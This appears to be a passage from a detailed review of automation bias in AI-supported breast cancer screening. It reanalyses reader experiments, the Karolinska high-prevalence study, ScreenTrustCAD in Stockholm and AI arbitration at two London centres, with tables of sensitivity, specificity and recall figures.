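The randomised result is the more trustworthy of the two, and it gives little reason to rely on heatmaps to protect against wrong advice. Explanations may still help with other tasks. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit among four radiologists who judged 200 images, but the images were already cropped to a suspicious finding, so the radiologists didn't have to search for it. Despite the Milan result, Pesapane cautions trainees in *What should we teach radiology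 residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

In the separate test of attitudes, radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both before they started reading. The videos had no clear effect on their errors. Kunar and colleagues cite experiments in which information about CAD did change how much people relied on it, so the content or timing of the warning may matter. A general video before the first case is probably a weak warning.

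### The errors of a commercial system

Invented advice may contain errors that a real product seldom makes. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) instead selected examinations that Lunit's mammography AI had got wrong. Ten readers from the National Health Service (NHS) screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 examinations without AI and again with it six weeks later. In the second session, the AI marked every area it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

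The set contained 40 cancers, 14 of which the AI had missed, and 20 healthy women, 14 of whom it had wrongly flagged. The table gives the median reader's results on these 28 errors.

| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% | +32 points |
| 14 healthy women the AI flagged | 21% | 39% | −18 points |

Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found ten when reading alone and between five and six with AI. This is the clearest measurement of excess error with a modern system, because the same people read the same images both times. Ordinary inconsistency cannot easily explain the drop, since random changes of mind would have gone in both directions.

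However, every reader worked without AI first, so anything else that made them stricter in the second session would also count as an effect of AI.

Readers recalled fewer healthy women, so they were not simply obeying the AI's marks, which would have led them to recall more. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) summarises an editorial in which the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser credits experienced readers with good judgement about false alarms. That is a little generous, since the median reader still recalled 61% of the healthy women whom the AI had flagged.

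A stricter threshold would explain both rows of the table. If only the threshold had changed, the formulas for d′ and c give about 45% for both measures, whereas the observed value was 39% for both. This calculation is rough because it uses medians from unusual cases, but it suggests that readers' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue changed less than their willingness to recall.

The AI may have caused this shift through its scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows the mammogram of a healthy woman with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers flagged a false abnormality on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A score of 35 out of 100 sounds low, and the examination would have been negative under the threshold of 40 that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used for a Lunit system. The readers who cleared her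 may have been following the score instead of rejecting the mark. If so, the false alarms in this experiment partly reassured readers, and a false alarm with a score of 90 might have led more of them to flag an abnormality.

Readers can copy human mistakes as well. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. The first opinion came at random from either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists. The second reader's odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The AI and the first radiologists made different mistakes, and the AI's may have been easier to recognise. But the experiment shows that a human first opinion can influence the second reader too.

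### Where readers look

Taib and colleagues recorded eye movements to find out whether wrong advice makes people search less. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, also recorded eye movements, in an experiment where AI improved detection. Their 12 screening radiologists, from ten institutions, read 150 examinations with and without AI. Half the women had cancer, and the researchers did not fill the set with AI errors. They used Transpara, a different product from the one in Taib's study, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

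| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib: fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 | −6% |
| Taib: length of a fixation, healthy women the AI flagged | 0.56 s | 0.54 s | −4% |
| Gommers: share of the breast that readers fixated | 11.1% | 9.5% | −14% |
| Gommers: time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | +23% |

A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to cancers the AI missed, but Hall and the abstract by Taib and colleagues attribute them to the AI's false alarms. Correct marks did not change how readers fixated.

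The differences in the Nottingham experiment by Taib and colleagues are statistically significant but tiny. Over a 25-second reading, a difference of 0.03 fixations per second adds up to less than one fixation. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched with less effort when the AI had failed to highlight the right area, and so did not detect the lesion. Reduced effort may be part of the explanation, but such a small reduction in looking seems unlikely to have nearly halved the number of cancers found. Averages over a whole mammogram also don't show whether the reader looked at the tumour.

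Eye-tracking researchers can distinguish three kinds of miss. In a search error, the reader never looks at the lesion. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it only briefly. In a decision error, the reader studies the lesion and dismisses it. Gommers and colleagues sorted their readers' misses this way, according to the figure captions in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). Doing the same for many cancers that an AI has missed would show whether the AI's advice shortens readers' search or changes their judgment of what they see. Asking readers to search the whole breast would help with search errors but do little for decision errors.

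There is some evidence that AI advice can change a reader's assessment without prompting another look at the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

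The pattern Gommers and colleagues found helps when the AI is right. Radiologists spent more time on lesions and less on the rest of the breast, and their total reading time hardly changed. Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured radiologists about clearly normal cases, while high scores made them look again. This reassurance is a risk when the AI gives a low score to a woman with cancer, because the tumour lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

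AI support doesn't always narrow the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a small experiment with chest X-rays in which readers using AI support spent more time on lesions, covered more of the lungs and had longer reading times. Whether AI support narrows the search may depend on the display, the type of image and how much time readers are willing to spend.

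### A gain on average and a loss on missed cancers

In the experiment by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists' AUC rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. Taken at face value, these two changes correspond to a rise in d′ from 2.1 to 2.5 with almost no change in threshold.

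This improvement is compatible with the large losses that Taib and colleagues found. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. In the invented figures below, readers have about the same average sensitivity as in the experiment by Gommers and colleagues, and about the same loss on cancers the AI missed as in Nottingham.

| | AI marks the cancer | AI misses the cancer | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
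| Number of cancers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Found without AI | 75 | 7 | 82 |
| Found with AI | 83 | 4 | 87 |

The readers find eight more of the cancers that the AI marks and three fewer of those it misses, a net gain of five. In general:

change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × G − m × L

Here m is the share of cancers that the AI misses, G is the gain in sensitivity on the cancers it marks, and L is the loss on those it misses. In the example, G is 8.9 points and L is 30 points. The gain and loss cancel out when m equals G/(G + L), which is about 23%. Below that share, readers find more cancers with the AI than without it.

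In the Nottingham set, the AI missed 35% of the cancers. If the same readers had reacted to its advice in the same way there, they would have lost almost five percentage points of sensitivity because the AI made so many errors.

The calculation depends on how often readers working alone would find the cancers that AI misses. In Nottingham the figure was 71%, which left room for a large drop in detection. In the two CAD experiments, unaided readers found only 46% and 37% of the cancers that the software left unmarked. If the cancers that modern AI misses in ordinary screening are as hard to find, the loss could be much smaller than 30 points.

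Some women are worse off even with a net gain. Among about 14,300 women screened, the AI in the example would lead a single reader to miss three cancers that the reader would otherwise have found. The benefit goes to other women, so an average gain is no reason to ignore these misses if a better display or a second reader could prevent them.

### Experience

Experience seems to protect readers from false alarms more than from missed cancers. When Dratsch and colleagues suggested a category that was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed the suggestion significantly more than either of the other groups. The clearest evidence comes from a very small experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI. Where the AI had wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced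 readers correctly called 63% of scans unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it, a drop of 40 percentage points. The drop was 13 points for moderately experienced readers and zero for very experienced ones.

Expertise seems to help less when the AI misses a cancer than when it marks a false one. The Nottingham readers had many years of experience and still lost 32 points, and in the British CAD trial the best readers seemed to lose most on the hardest cancers. The reason may be that a false mark directs experts to a spot they can examine and dismiss, while nothing directs them to a cancer the AI missed. But this pattern comes from comparing different experiments, and nobody has tested it with enough readers at each level of expertise.

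The remaining results are inconsistent. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant effect of experience, although few of their participants read many mammograms. In Milan, when wrong advice was shown first, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of readings and the most experienced in 30.0%. That is a difference of seven readings out of 60, and each group had two radiologists, so one unusually trusting person could have produced it.

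Less able readers may also gain more from AI. Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, found that AI raised sensitivity most among the radiologists who performed worst. A programme that gave AI only to its most experienced staff might therefore avoid some false alarms but lose much of the benefit.

### Error rates in experiments and in practice

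The advice was wrong in 27% to 30% of cases in the three experiments with planted errors, and in 47% of the Nottingham set. An AI with the same sensitivity and specificity as ordinary double reading in the MASAI trial would be wrong for 167 of 10,000 women, or 1.7%. Readers in the experiments therefore received wrong advice at 16 to 28 times that rate. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that such studies do not establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

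Readers who notice frequent AI errors probably trust the advice less than they would trust a better system, so multiplying the excess error by a realistic number of AI errors may not correct it properly. However, several readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues did not notice that CAD had become much worse. Similarly, Clauser writes that radiologists who are used to good results from AI in clinics may overlook a decline after a software update.

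The rarity of cancer could add to the problem. Kunar and colleagues report that accurate CAD makes people less likely to miss cancers when they are rare, while inaccurate CAD makes them more likely to. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year with an AI at the MASAI operating point would see about nine cancers that the AI missed and about 75 false alarms. Over months of such work, nearly every examination that the AI marked negative would be free of cancer, and the radiologist could come to trust the AI in a way that an experiment with 60 or 200 examinations cannot reproduce.

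## The Karolinska study of high prevalence and AI support

The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues shows the effects of high prevalence and AI support in the same women. Radiologists at the Karolinska University Hospital read 758 mammograms in ordinary screening. Years later, three other radiologists read the same mammograms as a test set in which half the women had cancer, first without AI and then with it. Without AI, they recalled far more women than the original readers had, both with and without cancer. With AI, they recalled fewer women in both groups, but still more than the original readers.

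Al-Bazzaz and colleagues explain the extra recalls by high prevalence and the move back by automation bias. The evidence for automation bias is stronger than the evidence for a prevalence effect, because the clinic and the test differed in much more than prevalence.

### The women, the readers and the AI

The mammograms came from a cohort of almost 500,000 women described in *A Multi-million Mammography Image Dataset and Population-Based Screening Cohort* (Dembrower, Lindholm and Strand, 2019). For tests of AI, Dembrower and colleagues set aside all 1,303 women from the Karolinska hospital with a first breast cancer, plus 10,000 randomly chosen healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues drew 379 women at random from each group, using mammograms from 2010 to 2013. They included cancers that the original readers had missed, so the choice of cases didn't depend on how well those readers had done.

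The two-year follow-up still favours the original readers slightly. Women they recalled had tests that could confirm cancer, whereas nobody investigated the study readers' suspicions. If a study reader spotted a cancer that doctors diagnosed only after more than two years, it counted as a false alarm. Because cancer is rare, this can have affected only a few of the 379 healthy women.

Two of the three study radiologists shared the first readings, and Al-Bazzaz did all the second readings without knowing the first result. When either reader flagged an examination, two of the three discussed it. Six weeks later they repeated the process with AI scores and marks on the screen during both the individual readings and the consensus discussions. In both sessions, they had no earlier images, biopsy history or other information about the women.

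Nobody told the radiologists how common cancer was in the set. Two of the three, Al-Bazzaz and Janicijevic, may have had some idea anyway, because they co-wrote the paper.

Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020) set the AI's threshold of 40 in *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment*, matching it to the 96.6% average specificity of first readers in Stockholm screening. The AI's specificity in the new set was 96.0%, so the healthy women were about as easy to clear as usual, and difficult cases can't explain the many false alarms that followed.

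### Four operating points

The human results in the table are decisions made after consensus discussion, whereas the AI's result is its own reading at the threshold of 40.

| | Cancers called positive | Sensitivity | Healthy women called negative | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 of 379 | 61% | 373 of 379 | 98% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Study, without AI | 307 of 379 | 81% | 255 of 379 | 67% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
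| Study, with AI | 284 of 379 | 75% | 326 of 379 | 86% | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 261 of 379 | 69% | 364 of 379 | 96% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

The paper misprints two of these figures. The abstract gives the original specificity as 323 of 379, which would be 85%, and the running text gives the number of AI flags as 352 instead of 276. The "7% decrease" in sensitivity and "28% increase" in specificity in the paper's discussion are relative changes. AI lowered sensitivity by 6 percentage points and raised specificity by 19.

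The drop in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they recalled without it, and recalled 16 that they missed without it. A test for paired readings gives a p-value of about 0.003 for this difference. But the test treats the three radiologists as fixed, so the result is only weak evidence of how other radiologists would react to the same AI.

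The radiologists' threshold, measured by c, moved about halfway to the AI's. At least 38 of the 53 healthy women they recalled with AI had a negative AI result, as did at least 23 of the 284 cancers, so the radiologists did not simply adopt the AI's results.

### Did the radiologists discriminate less well in the test?

Under the equal-spread model, a more lenient threshold can't explain the difference between the original screening and the study without AI. Readers with a d′ of 2.43 who let their specificity fall to 67% would have found 98% of the cancers, not 81%. They could have found 81% at a specificity of 94%, with 23 false recalls instead of 124. On this reading, the study radiologists were worse at telling cancer from no cancer, and AI partly compensated for this.

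The equal-spread model fits this set poorly, because some of the cancers were probably invisible. When Dembrower and colleagues looked back at earlier mammograms, read as negative, of women who later had cancer, they found signs of a tumour in 72 women and none in 177. The original screening missed 147 of the 379 cancers in the study. If the same share of those 147 (71%) had no visible signs, readers could recall about 105 cancers, or 28% of the total, only by luck.

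Suppose that a quarter of the cancers look exactly like healthy breasts and that readers have a d′ of 3 for the rest. A single ROC curve then comes within two percentage points of all four results:

| | Specificity | Sensitivity on the single curve | Observed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 98% | 61% | 61% |
| Study, without AI | 67% | 83% | 81% |
| Study, with AI | 86% | 76% | 75% |
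| AI alone | 96% | 68% | 69% |

The table shows that the fall in d′ without AI and the rise with AI could both come from the formula rather than from a change in discrimination. It doesn't prove that discrimination stayed the same, because the two assumptions were chosen to fit.

The same thing happens in data without AI. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read 200 mammograms, about 15% of them from women with cancer. Their sensitivity was 84% and their specificity 64%, which gives a d′ of 1.35. More than half of their false alarms were in BI-RADS category 3, "probably benign". Counting category 3 as negative, without changing how the radiologists read any image, would change sensitivity to 74% and specificity to 84%, close to the Stockholm results with AI, and raise d′ to 1.64.

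The formula works better when every cancer is visible. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019), five radiologists read 200 examinations, including 20 with cancers that an expert had located in the images. The radiologists first recalled as many women as they liked, then at most 30, then at most 20. Between the first and last session, median sensitivity fell from 80% to 55% and specificity rose from 81% to 95%, but d′ stayed between 1.7 and 1.8. A limit on recalls, without AI, shifted the threshold further than AI did in Stockholm. If the Stockholm radiologists had also read their set under such a limit, the comparison would have shown whether AI did more than make them stricter.

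The Stockholm radiologists graded each examination from 1 to 5, so Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could plot full ROC curves with and without AI, but their paper includes none. Until someone plots them, it is safest to treat the AI's main effect as a change in threshold and to leave open whether it improved discrimination.

### Where the false alarms came from

Part of the difference between the original screening and the study without AI arose in the consensus discussions. In the original screening, the readers flagged 17 healthy women. Consensus cleared 11 of them but also dismissed 9 of 241 correctly flagged cancers. In the study without AI, the readers flagged 126 healthy women, and consensus made the results worse by clearing two of them and 11 women with cancer.

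Before consensus, d′ was 2.04 in the original screening and 1.42 in the study without AI. This gap of 0.62 grew to 1.11 after consensus, so nearly half of the apparent loss of discrimination comes from the consensus step, which filtered out needless recalls in the clinic but failed to do so in the study. The study radiologists had no earlier images to help resolve doubts, and a needless recall would not have harmed anyone.

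Missing images also affect individual readings. Akwo, Trieu and Lewis (2023), in *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists’ observer performance?*, reviewed 15 studies and found that specificity averaged 87.5% with earlier mammograms and 80.5% without them, while sensitivity hardly changed. Among the studies that reported specificity, the largest fall was from 96% to 87%, for three radiologists reading film mammograms.

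These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the change was due to prevalence. In the two mammography experiments that varied real prevalence, in Boston and South Carolina, c fell by about 0.07 for each doubling of the odds of cancer. Raising prevalence from 0.7% to 50% should therefore lower c by about 0.5, but in Stockholm it fell by 1.15. A shift of 0.5 applied to the original readers' flags would reduce specificity from 96% to 88%. Removing the earlier images would reduce it further, to 82% if their effect was average and to about 70% if it was as large as in the film study. The observed specificity was 67%.

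High prevalence and missing images together could thus explain between half and nearly all of the fall. This estimate applies results for single readers to a pair and assumes that the two effects can be added together, so it can't show which mattered more.

Differences between readers are a less likely explanation. Salim, Dembrower and colleagues (2020), in *Range of Radiologist Performance in a Population-based Screening Cohort*, sorted high-volume readers in Stockholm into four groups by performance. Average sensitivity ranged from 63% to 84% across the groups, but average specificity only from 95% to 98%. If two readers each had a specificity of 95% and their errors were unrelated, both would clear about 90% of healthy women. The radiologists in the Karolinska study worked in the same kind of programme and are very unlikely to recall a third of healthy women in their daily work.

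The laboratory effect probably contributed too. The nine American radiologists in *The "laboratory" effect* also performed better in the clinic than in a test. The 28 radiologists described above had a specificity of 64% at a prevalence of only 15%, so specificity can be that low even when far fewer than half the women in a set have cancer.

Sensitivity rose even though the study radiologists worked from the images alone, without knowing which women had reported symptoms such as a lump. The original readers had that information, because Swedish programmes keep women with symptoms in screening.

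### Which decisions changed with AI

With AI, the first readers withdrew 66 flags and added two, while Al-Bazzaz withdrew 102 and added four. Ordinary inconsistency would have produced many changes in both directions, so something made all three radiologists stricter in the second session.

The paper reports that the first readers withdrew 21% of their flags and the second reader 41%. The 41% is calculated from a base of 251 flags, which seems to leave out 153 examinations that Al-Bazzaz had graded 5. Including them lowers the figure to about 25%. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Al-Bazzaz was the more or the less experienced reader, so the small remaining difference is not evidence that experience affects susceptibility.

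Of the 168 withdrawn flags, 111 were on healthy women and 57 on women with cancer. All but seven were on examinations that the radiologist had graded 3, the mildest suspicion that usually counted as a flag. Radiologists almost never withdrew a flag on an examination they had graded 5. With AI support, they therefore mostly withdrew doubtful flags, many of which they might never have raised in a clinic.

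The table combines the readers' figures for the four most common signs of cancer. An examination can show more than one sign. An asymmetry is an area that looks denser than the same area in the other breast, and an architectural distortion is tissue pulled out of its normal pattern without a visible mass.

| Sign | Flags withdrawn | Withdrawn flags that were cancers | Wrong withdrawals as a share of all flags |
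|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | 17 of 215 (8%) | 12 | 5.6% |
| Mass | 73 of 518 (14%) | 29 | 5.6% |
| Asymmetry | 34 of 166 (20%) | 4 | 2.4% |
| Architectural distortion | 46 of 202 (23%) | 10 | 5.0% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that erroneous AI information changed the radiologists' minds more often when the signs were subtle. Their counts support this for changes overall, but not for wrong changes. The radiologists withdrew few flags on calcifications, but most of those were on cancers. They withdrew many flags on asymmetries, but hardly any of those were on cancers. The paper doesn't give the number of cancers with each sign, so the risk to a woman whose cancer shows as an asymmetry could still be high. The sign counts also seem to omit more than a third of the withdrawn flags.

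The number of signs made a clearer difference. Radiologists withdrew 24% of flags on examinations with one sign, 19% on those with two and 4% on those with three or more.

Radiologists may have abandoned some of these flags more readily because they had no earlier images. In a later experiment, Akwo and colleagues found that when the cancers were architectural distortions, radiologists classified 86% of examinations correctly with earlier images and 74% without them. A radiologist who can't check whether a distortion is new has more reason to defer to a low AI score.

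After consensus, the drop in recalled cancers with AI was mainly among small tumours. The radiologists recalled 134 invasive cancers of up to 15 mm without AI and 119 with it, compared with 134 and 128 for larger ones. Of the 77 cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes, they recalled 9 fewer with AI. Doctors measured the tumours at diagnosis, up to two years after the mammogram, so a cancer counted as large may have been small or invisible in the image.

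### Changes that AI may not have caused

The AI's influence on individual readers cannot explain all 39 lost cancers. In the second session, the readers newly flagged only five cancers, yet the radiologists recalled 16 that they had not recalled before. The other 11 must be cancers whose flags the consensus discussion had cancelled in the first session, when it cancelled exactly 11. By the same arithmetic, neither reader flagged 28 of the 39 lost cancers in the second session, and the consensus discussion cancelled the flags on the other 11.

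The discussions overturned 11 correct flags in each session, but none of the same ones, which looks more like inconsistency than a response to AI. A fairer summary of the individual readings is that 28 cancers lost all their flags with AI and five gained one, which gives the same net loss of 23.

The study had no second reading without AI to show how much of this would have happened anyway. The session with AI always came second, so practice or second thoughts about the first session could have contributed. Other experiments suggest that rereading alone has little effect. When five Australian readers read a set twice under identical conditions, Soh and colleagues measured a median sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 82% both times. But those readers had seen far fewer cancers than the Stockholm radiologists, who had just flagged 59% of a list and could have decided to be stricter next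 time even without AI.

Average reading time also fell with AI, from 21 seconds to 13. Three-quarters of the readings with AI took 15 seconds or less, while three-quarters of those without it took at least 16. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which AI lengthened reading from 63 to 72 seconds. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues stopped timing when the radiologist decided whether to flag a case, before any findings were described. This explains why their times were short, but not why AI reduced reading time in their study and increased it in the earlier one. Some of the time saved may have come from seeing the images a second time. The AI may also have led radiologists to end their search sooner, but the study didn't record where they looked.

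The paper's comparison with earlier work on automation bias is mistaken. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues say that readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues incorrectly followed the AI in 20% to 45% of cases, but those percentages are the share of cases in which readers were right despite wrong advice. The Stockholm figures instead measure how often a withdrawn flag was a mistake. Calculating excess error would require the radiologists' results with and without AI on the 118 cancers that the AI missed, and the paper doesn't give those results.

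### The missing low-prevalence reading

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and subconsciously became more lenient. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report whether the share of examinations they flagged rose during the first session. Radiologists who expected a set enriched with cancers from the start would have shown no rise.

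A direct test would have required the same three radiologists to read the same cancers in a list where cancer was rare. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a list with all 379 cancers would contain about 54,000 examinations. Even at 5% it would contain 7,580, ten times as many as the study used. The original screening decisions were a substitute that required no extra reading, but they were made by other people, who had more information and were deciding about real patients.

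No one in the Karolinska study read mammograms at low prevalence with AI support. The study has the other three conditions of a two-by-two experiment: low prevalence without AI, from the clinic, and high prevalence with and without AI, from the laboratory. It therefore can't show whether AI has a different effect when cancer is rare, which a screening programme would need to know.

### The same rates in ordinary screening

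The next table applies the three human operating points to 10,000 women, 70 of whom have cancer.

| | Cancers found | False recalls | Women recalled for each cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 43 | 157 | 5 |
| Study, without AI | 57 | 3,249 | 58 |
| Study, with AI | 52 | 1,389 | 27 |

At these rates, AI would prevent about 440 false recalls for each additional cancer missed. The benefit would outweigh the harm even if a missed cancer is 162 times as bad as a false recall, as in the American estimate used earlier.

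No screening programme could operate at the study's recall rates. Dembrower and colleagues put the usual recall rate in Sweden at about 3%, or 300 of 10,000 women, while the study radiologists would recall 3,306 without AI and 1,441 with it. According to *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read*, Swedish readers flag only about 540 of 10,000 examinations before consensus. So many recalls would overwhelm assessment clinics within days, and radiologists who saw hundreds of healthy women come back would soon become stricter. They would also have earlier images and would know that cancer is rare. The figure for the original screening is more realistic but imprecise, because it rests on only six false recalls. The true number of false recalls per 10,000 women could be anywhere from about 60 to 340.

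In ordinary screening, the AI's effect might even be the opposite. The original pair of readers had a sensitivity of 64% before consensus, and the AI had 69%. Both had a specificity of 96%. Radiologists who started with the readers' accuracy and moved towards the AI's would find slightly more cancers, with about the same number of false alarms.

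## How readers treat AI in real screening programmes

In ordinary screening, the best-documented problem is under-reliance on the AI. Panels of radiologists dismiss many of its flags, including some that are correct. This is compatible with the laboratory experiments, where the largest losses came from cancers that the AI had missed. Screening programmes record within weeks what people do with an AI flag, but a cancer missed by both the AI and the reader appears only later, as an interval cancer. Most studies of AI in real programmes don't yet have data on interval cancers.

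### ScreenTrustCAD in Stockholm

Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and Lunit's AI system, Insight MMG, each assessed the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The trial's main result was that one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists and 269 for all three together, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*.

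In March 2025, Karin Dembrower and colleagues published a follow-up in the journal *Radiology* on what the consensus discussion did with each kind of flag. The table combines figures from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among recalled women |
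|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | about 480 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The AI was the only reader to flag almost as many women as a single radiologist was. The panel recalled a third as many women from the AI-only group as from the radiologist-only group, but found twice as many cancers among those it recalled. The 19 cancers in the AI-only group are the difference between the 250 that two radiologists found and the 269 that the two radiologists and the AI found together.

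The panel also gave little weight to a negative AI result. When both radiologists flagged an examination that the AI had passed, the panel recalled the woman four times as often as when only one radiologist had flagged it. But the recalled women were no more likely to have cancer.

The panel accepted 28 false recalls for each cancer among women flagged by one radiologist, but between three and four among women flagged by the AI. If it had applied one standard to every flag, it would have stopped recalling women in each group at about the same chance of cancer. Dembrower and colleagues conclude that radiologists rely on a colleague's suspicion more than on the AI's, and that trials may therefore underestimate what AI can do.

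The argument has a gap because these yields are averages, whereas a panel's standard shows in the cases it only just recalls or only just dismisses. Perhaps 86 of the AI's flags were fairly convincing and the other 1,800 were so weak that the panel was right to dismiss them. On the American estimate that a missed cancer is 162 times as bad as a false recall, recalling all 1,800 women would have been worthwhile if more than 11 had a cancer that further tests could find. At a ratio of 18, the lowest that Dutch practice implies, about 95 would have needed to have such a cancer. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers planned to count the interval cancers once enough time had passed.

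The AI's flags were probably also harder to confirm by eye, because two radiologists had already read every examination in the AI-only group and flagged nothing. Dembrower and colleagues accept that less obvious signs, rather than mistrust, could explain the low recall rate. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes another programme, which used AI as an additional reader. Of the cancers found this way, 83% were invasive and 47% measured 10 mm or less, so many were small, but a panel could safely ignore few of them.

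Some of the AI's advantage came from in situ cancers, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue and may be less urgent. For invasive cancers only, Diagnostic Imaging gives a yield of 13% for recalls prompted by the AI alone and 3% for those prompted by one radiologist alone, which narrows the gap from more than sixfold to about fourfold. The panel still seems to have wanted more evidence before acting on an AI flag than on a radiologist's, but these figures don't show how many cancers it missed as a result.

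### Arbitration at two London centres

Warren and colleagues had 39 months of follow-up, so they could find out what happened to women after a flag on their mammograms was dismissed. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women to compare two arrangements. One kept the decisions of the original two readers, and the other replaced the second reader with an AI from Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 examinations that needed it in either arrangement.

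The pairs worked at their own centres and could see earlier mammograms, the human readers' notes and, where relevant, the AI's marks, which were boxes around suspicious areas without scores. About 7% of the arbitrated examinations came from women with cancer, so the cases resembled normal arbitration far more than a typical enriched set does. But the decisions affected no patients, and only one of the 22 readers had used AI before.

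The next table shows how many women were flagged and how many were still recalled after arbitration. The counts were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 352 cancers found at the original screening | 352 → 326 (7% dismissed) | 349 → 325 (7% dismissed) |
| 136 interval cancers | 21 → 8 (62% dismissed) | 44 → 12 (73% dismissed) |
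| 235 cancers found at the next screening | 30 → 13 (57% dismissed) | 80 → 19 (76% dismissed) |
| 44,879 healthy women | 3,900 → 1,570 (60% dismissed) | 5,300 → 1,440 (73% dismissed) |

Before arbitration, AI raised the share of later interval cancers that were flagged at screening from 15.4% to 32.4%. After arbitration, the difference was much smaller, with 5.9% flagged without AI and 8.8% with it.

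Distrust of AI can't be the whole reason. In both arrangements, the pairs dismissed flags on cancers diagnosed later about as often as flags on healthy women, so they evidently couldn't tell the two apart, even when a human colleague had raised the suspicion. The original programme had also missed these cancers, so it isn't surprising that another pair of radiologists had trouble seeing them.

In some cases, the AI had also flagged the right woman for the wrong reason. The pairs overruled 93 correct AI recalls, and experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of them:

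- In 24 women, the AI marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it marked the cancer and at least one harmless area.
- In four women with more than one cancer, it marked one and missed another.
- In 36, it marked only the wrong place.

Overruling the AI in those 36 cases was reasonable on the evidence the pair had. A recall might still have found the cancer, but only by luck, through the extra imaging done at assessment. The same problem inflates the AI's figures before arbitration. On its own, the AI flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers but marked the cancer itself in only 16%. Since it also marked something in 7% of healthy women, some of its correct recalls must have been false alarms in women who happened to have cancer.

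The 24 women with a single, correct mark are the clearest cases of readers relying too little on the AI. In the 20 women who also had marks on harmless areas, those extra marks may have made the correct one less convincing. Across the 93 cancers where readers overruled the AI, it placed an average of 1.27 false marks per examination, compared with 0.12 in healthy women.

Earlier mammograms may also have misled the pairs. They were available for three-quarters of the overruled cancers, compared with half of all the examinations that went to arbitration with AI. Google's system uses only the current images. A radiologist who sees that a marked area hasn't changed in three years has a good reason to dismiss the mark, although a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged.

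Of the 21 readers who answered a survey at the end, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 complained that it flagged too many calcifications. Their caution had some basis, since the AI marked 3,124 healthy women for recall. The pairs correctly overruled it in 2,307 of those cases, which prevented needless recalls. With these corrections, screening with AI was about as accurate as screening by two human readers, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%.

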